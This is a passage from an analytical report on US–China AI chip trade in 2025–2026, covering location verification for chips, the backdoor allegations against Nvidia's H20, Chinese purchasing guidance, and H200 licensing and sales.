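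The bill is most likely to become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. By July 2026, Senate negotiators were planning to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers were still negotiating in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

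### How a chip can prove where it is

Satellite positioning works badly for verifying a chip's location. The signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative uses the time a message takes to travel.

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number over the internet, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the server measures how long the reply took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

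Suppose the server is in Singapore and a buyer has a licence to keep its chips in nearby Malaysia. A correctly signed reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sent the number. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message had to go out and back, so the chip is at most

300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres

away. Signals on the internet travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, which lowers the realistic limit to 400 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and 26 at the usual internet speed, so this chip can't be in Shenzhen.

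A slow reply proves much less, because a delay of 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one next door on a congested network. The test can therefore clear a chip of suspicion, but it can't show by itself that someone has smuggled it. With several servers in different places, an investigator can narrow down where the chip is.

Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to cheat. A smuggler can route messages along a longer path to hide where a chip is, or use fast private lines to make it seem closer than it would on the ordinary internet. Private lines can't carry messages faster than light, but they can mislead a server operator who assumes normal internet delays. A smuggler who takes over a landmark server can falsify the measurements directly. The method also can't find a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, because the chip has to be running and online to reply.

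Tracking would cost little for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, would cost under $1 million to develop, and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They also report that a rudimentary version has already worked on the H100. With suitable firmware, it would probably also work on the H20, which shares the H100's silicon. The CAC's claim that the technology was mature therefore had some basis in the case of tracking.

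### Tracking, shutdown, management software and backdoors

Its claim about remote shutdown was much weaker, because a location check lets a server estimate how far away a chip is but does not let anyone turn the chip off or read the data on it.

Disabling a chip remotely requires a further mechanism that makes it respond to an outside command or prevents it from running without authorization. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats remote locking as a possible later step that would depend on other controls in the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a different design, in which a chip determines its own location and limits its operation in places under export controls.

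The Chip Security Act does not require backdoors or kill switches. Its text rules out that reading, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. But Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Whoever controlled those licences could effectively shut chips down.

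Data-centre operators install ordinary management software to watch for faults and keep their machines running well, and they can remove it. A backdoor, by contrast, is hidden from the operator and bypasses the device's normal security.

By that definition, a tracking function that Congress publicly orders is not a backdoor, but that may not reassure a Chinese buyer much. If the buyer worries that the US government could interfere with a data centre in Shanghai, a shutdown power written into American law would be as bad as a secret one.

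### Nvidia's denial and the state-media replies

Nvidia denied the allegation the same evening. A spokesperson said its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

The next day a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs", as reported in Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. Many outlets attributed it to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that the paper never printed it. Meng Fanzhe, an editor in its commentary section, posted it on one of the paper's WeChat accounts, with a video version. This matters because a commentary in the printed paper can express the agreed view of China's leaders. The China Media Project read Meng's post as an attempt to make Nvidia uncomfortable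 without committing the leadership to a position.

In August, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. It wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which answered the CAC and opposed American proposals for such features. Nvidia mainly argued that a control built into hardware is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit and owners could not remove. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The government was to have access to the keys, but researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the built-in access undermined users' trust.

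This argument is strong against a kill switch, because an attacker who learned how to trigger one could disable hospitals and power grids as well as smuggled chips. It is weaker against location checks, which reveal only a chip's identity and its approximate distance from a landmark server, whereas the Clipper chip was designed to give the government access to private messages. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that mandatory location checks would also create new vulnerabilities. That risk is real, because any added firmware can contain mistakes, but its size depends on how much of the chip the firmware can access.

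In its post, Nvidia also rejected the comparison with "find my phone", arguing that the phone's owner controls that feature. It denied that its chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware, but did not say whether an H20 could support a location check, which was technically the most plausible part of the CAC's claim.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that Nvidia's chips could carry out a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*. It also called the H20 outdated and bad for the environment. It concluded that consumers "certainly have the option not to buy it", the Gulf Daily News reported.

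### The evidence

The CAC's statement named no flaw, component or test result, and gave no example of an H20 sending out data or obeying an outside command, so security specialists had little to examine. The American security expert Bruce Schneier posted the accusation a week later in Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). He added no technical finding, and the first reader to comment asked whether such backdoors were possible.

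Nvidia, too, offered little evidence. In its blog post, the company recommended "independent validation" as part of good security but cited no outside audit of the H20.

Nvidia could not easily have proved that the H20 had no backdoor, since even a thorough audit can miss a function that stays dormant until someone triggers it. Chinese engineers were better placed to test the accusation, because companies were running H20s in their own data centres and could look for connections they couldn't explain. Operators could also block outside commands by cutting the servers off from the internet. Nvidia had a strong commercial reason not to build a backdoor, because its discovery would have damaged the company's sales everywhere. The accusation that the H20 already had one is therefore unproven and rather unlikely, but the fear that the US government might require tracking in later chips was reasonable.

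### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia made that fear more concrete in December 2025, when it announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America, the company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia's technology estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H20.

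According to the financial site Parameter, customers choose whether to install the software, and Nvidia says the software can't shut down a chip. That makes it management software, not a backdoor, but it also limits its use against smugglers, who can choose not to install it. Still, the software showed that Nvidia could build a location check, as the CAC had said.

### From the summons to the buying advice

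The summons could affect sales even without a formal finding. By 12 August 2025, less than two weeks after the summons, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice was strongest for government and national security work. Micron was shut out of that kind of work only after the CAC announced that it had failed a cybersecurity review, whereas the H20 notices went out privately, before the CAC had published any finding about the chip.

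## Chinese pressure not to buy Nvidia's chips, August 2025 to December 2026

In August 2025, as the US government began licensing H20 sales to China again, Chinese officials told firms not to buy the chip. The United States later allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, but China kept most of those out too. Chinese officials imposed most of the restrictions through purchasing guidance that they gave to companies but never published.

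### The 15 per cent share

On 10 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and its American rival AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. President Trump confirmed the deal the next day, saying he had asked for 20 per cent and Jensen Huang had bargained him down. Trump also called the H20 "obsolete".

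The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and American export control law bars fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that US officials expected the government to receive at least 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales but had published no regulation requiring it. By then some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had not resumed sales, according to Asianet Newsable. Washington may have caused part of the delay that August by not setting rules for what Nvidia had to pay or how.

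### The notices about the H20

In notices that Bloomberg described on 12 August, Chinese officials discouraged firms from using the H20. In some, the officials also asked why the firms bought the chip instead of a Chinese one and whether they had found security problems in it. Reuters reported the same day that officials had called in Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to explain their purchases. The officials worried that Nvidia might have to give the US government information about its Chinese customers to get a licence.

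Other reports described a firmer instruction. According to The Information, an American technology publication, the CAC told large technology companies to suspend all purchases of Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported that the guidance came from the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The commission reportedly asked firms to avoid all Nvidia chips, not only the H20.

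The Financial Times also reported that remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had insulted some senior Chinese leaders and pushed regulators to act. Lutnick said on television on 15 July that the United States was not selling China its best chips, its second best or "even our third best". He added that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack".

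The timing fits this account, since China's security ministry warned about foreign chips six days later and the CAC summoned Nvidia ten days after that. But Lutnick's remarks can't have started the policy, because Bloomberg had reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were discouraging firms from buying the H20 and steering them towards domestic chips. More likely, Lutnick helped the officials who already wanted tighter limits by saying publicly that the sales were meant to make China dependent.

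Within days of the notices, Nvidia reportedly told some suppliers to stop work on the H20.

### The RTX Pro 6000D, customs checks and state data centres

Nvidia had another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, from the newer Blackwell generation. Its memory was cheaper than the H20's and about a third as fast, slow enough to keep the chip within the US limits of April 2025. On 17 September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands.

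The newspaper reported that Chinese regulators had first asked domestic chipmakers how their products compared with Nvidia's, and had concluded that Chinese chips now matched or beat the ones Nvidia could legally sell in China. Those Nvidia chips were deliberately weakened, so the conclusion didn't mean that China had caught up with Nvidia. The order may have cost Nvidia little. Reuters had reported a day earlier that demand for the RTX Pro 6000D was weak and that some large firms had not ordered any, partly because they thought it too expensive for what it could do.

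In October the Financial Times reported that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to check chip shipments and make sure that firms had stopped ordering the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D. The officers later began looking for smuggled Nvidia chips as well. Customs had previously given such imports little attention if the importer paid the duties. With the checks in place, a company that ignored the regulators' guidance could now lose its shipment.

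On 5 November Reuters reported a rule for state-funded data centres. New projects could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The report came six days after Trump and Xi agreed to their trade truce in Busan.

### The evidence for the guidance

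These details all come from news reports that relied on unnamed sources. The reports agree on the direction of the policy but differ on how strict it was. Some of the differences may be real, because separate agencies could have given separate firms different instructions.

Chinese officials have said little. When journalists asked about the RTX Pro 6000D order, a foreign ministry spokesman neither confirmed nor denied it and repeated China's general opposition to discrimination in trade and technology. In November 2026 the industry ministry and the planning commission did not respond to Reuters' questions about chip imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

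The best evidence that China restricted purchases is Nvidia's August 2026 quarterly report, because a company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors in such a filing. Nvidia wrote that the United States had granted H20 licences from August 2025, but that the Chinese government restricted the sales and Nvidia could not sell its H20 inventory. It also wrote that China's public questions about vulnerabilities in the H20 had discouraged customers. The filing does not identify the agencies, the firms they contacted or the wording of any order, so press reports are still the source for those details.

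Nvidia had earlier given a broader explanation. In the company's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress said large H20 orders had "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and "the increasingly competitive market in China". Some buyers may therefore have chosen Chinese chips without any pressure.

### US approval of the H200

Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, and more and faster memory than the H100 or the H20. It is good for both training and running large models. The US still barred sales of Blackwell data-centre chips to China.

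The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy on 13 January 2026. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* reported that the bureau would now consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, if exporters showed that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers and that the Chinese buyers had passed screening. The rule also allowed a company to ship to China at most half the computing power that it shipped to American customers for the same product.

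Trump imposed the 25 per cent as an import tariff the next day. Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan and could normally go to China without entering the United States, but the licences require an inspection in the United States before shipment, and the chips become subject to the tariff when they arrive there. The tariff avoids the most obvious constitutional objection to the 15 per cent deal, though its purpose is similar. Nvidia reported that it could not pass any of the cost on to customers.

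The first licences followed in February. By July the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese firms, including Tencent and ByteDance, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

### China's refusal and partial opening

China had begun blocking the H200 before the US issued the first licence. In mid-January, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had told shipping agents that the chip was not permitted, and that officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that China had approved several hundred thousand H200s for three large internet companies. Nothing close to that number arrived in the following months. In late February, Nvidia said it had earned no revenue from the licences and did not know whether China would admit any chips. Either the approvals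 had conditions that the companies could not meet, or officials changed their minds.

In July 2026, the Chinese government told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's chips, but that each would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). AsiaOne, citing The Information, adds that the approvals were for training and might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted firms to use Chinese processors first for inference (running trained models).

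On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 shipments so far were "trivial". By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared each of them to buy up to 100,000. China wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland and told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs regime.

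Hong Kong can't power so many chips, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Chips stored there are of little use until China lets them cross the border or their buyers find a data centre elsewhere.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

By early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people told Reuters, according to AsiaOne. One source said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 over the previous few months. Small numbers had also entered through intermediaries and indirect routes.

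| Quantity | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| US limit for ByteDance and Tencent, each | up to 100,000 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026, each | about 10,000 |
| Total that China was reportedly considering in July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| Reportedly stored in Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 |

ByteDance and Tencent had received about a tenth of what the United States would let them buy. The reported stockpile was 30 times their combined deliveries and more than three times the largest total China was said to be considering.

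The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence. If Kessler was right that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong by mid-July, nearly all 600,000 must have arrived within four months. Reuters had reported a planned price of around $27,000 per chip in December 2025. At that price the stockpile would be worth

600,000 × $27,000 = $16.2 billion

That is about 15 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the three months to 25 October. But Nvidia had forecast no revenue from data-centre processors in China for that quarter, and its total revenue beat its forecast by only $7.8 billion.

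One possible explanation is that Nvidia or a distributor still owns many of the chips. Another is that some were sold first to buyers elsewhere. Reuters' sources did not say who owned them. A large stockpile is plausible, since China had told firms to use Hong Kong, but the number is a rough claim from two people that neither Nvidia nor a government has confirmed.

### The effect on Nvidia's sales

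According to AlphaStreet, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, but in the next quarter it sold none to China and about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere. Nvidia had thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls. It sold about $50 million worth, roughly 0.1 per cent of its data-centre revenue. That October, Huang said Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

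The H200 did little to restore Nvidia's business in China. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, from late January to late July 2026, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments, less than a tenth of the $4.5 billion H20 charge in 2025. An unsold H200 also costs Nvidia less than an unsold H20, because Nvidia can sell it in other countries.

After that charge, Nvidia shipped what it called "a fraction" of the H200s the licences allowed. These shipments made up less than 1 per cent of its $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to July 2026, or less than $890 million. At $27,000 each, that would be fewer than 33,000 chips, which is consistent with the reports of small deliveries.

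Throughout this period, Nvidia has left sales of data-centre processors to China out of its revenue forecasts. It excluded them from its quarterly forecasts of $65 billion in November 2025 and $108 billion in August 2026. Its November 2026 forecast of $130 billion also excluded them, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue has doubled in a year without the Chinese market, so China's refusal to buy has limited Nvidia's growth without putting the company in financial danger.

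### What Chinese firms wanted and what China could make

Chinese companies kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips. In September 2025, weeks after the first notices, Reuters reported that Alibaba and ByteDance wanted reassurance that Nvidia was still processing their H20 orders. At the end of the year, it reported that Chinese firms had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Some of those orders may have been inflated, since buyers often order more than they need when they expect a shortage.

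Domestic supply was much smaller. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each has about 79 per cent of the H200's computing power, so the planned output would equal

600,000 × 0.79 = 474,000 H200s

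on paper, less than a quarter of the reported orders. Other Chinese firms also make AI chips, but the US restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment limit them too.

Software matters as well as computing power. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek's engineers ran into persistent technical problems, so they trained the model on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's for inference. A company can move a finished model to new hardware fairly easily, but a fault in one chip during training can interrupt the whole run.

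Scarcity also raised prices. By the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, one source told Reuters. A server with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not legally sell there, cost more than 20 million yuan. Large companies could pay such prices or rent computing power abroad more easily than small ones.

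Chinese firms also turned to a weaker Nvidia product that met US limits. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. Their combined list price was above $35 billion, about twice Nvidia's revenue from China in fiscal 2025. If China lets the cards in, it will have relaxed the policy it applied to the RTX Pro 6000D a year earlier. But experience with the H20 showed that orders are unreliable until Chinese officials approve them.

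### Why China held the chips back

China's desire for self-sufficiency best explains the pressure. If Chinese companies could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, they would have less reason to put up with the faults of domestic ones, and Huawei and its rivals would lose the customers they need to improve. It also explains why China opened the market only partly. Analysts quoted by Feng called the July opening a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of chips for training while domestic makers caught up. China admitted Nvidia chips for training, the work its own chips did worst, and reserved inference for Chinese suppliers.

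The approach seems to have helped those suppliers. James (2026) argues in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken the Chinese market. The size of the RTX Pro 5500 orders suggests that domestic chips had a less secure hold on the market than James claims.

Security is a good reason to keep foreign chips out of government and military systems, where the first notices were strictest, but it explains the policy as a whole less well. Officials who believed that Nvidia's chips contained backdoors would have had little reason to let ByteDance and Tencent, which hold data on hundreds of millions of people, install 10,000 each. The fear that Washington could cut off supplies, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, is a more persuasive explanation and also an argument for self-sufficiency.

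Bargaining with the United States probably affected the timing. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that China wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers needed more than they needed the H20. Refusing Nvidia's weaker chips showed Washington that it would have to offer something better. But China did not drop the restrictions after the Busan truce, or when the United States approved the far stronger H200. If the guidance had mainly been a way to get better chips, China would have had good reason to accept the H200 in large numbers.
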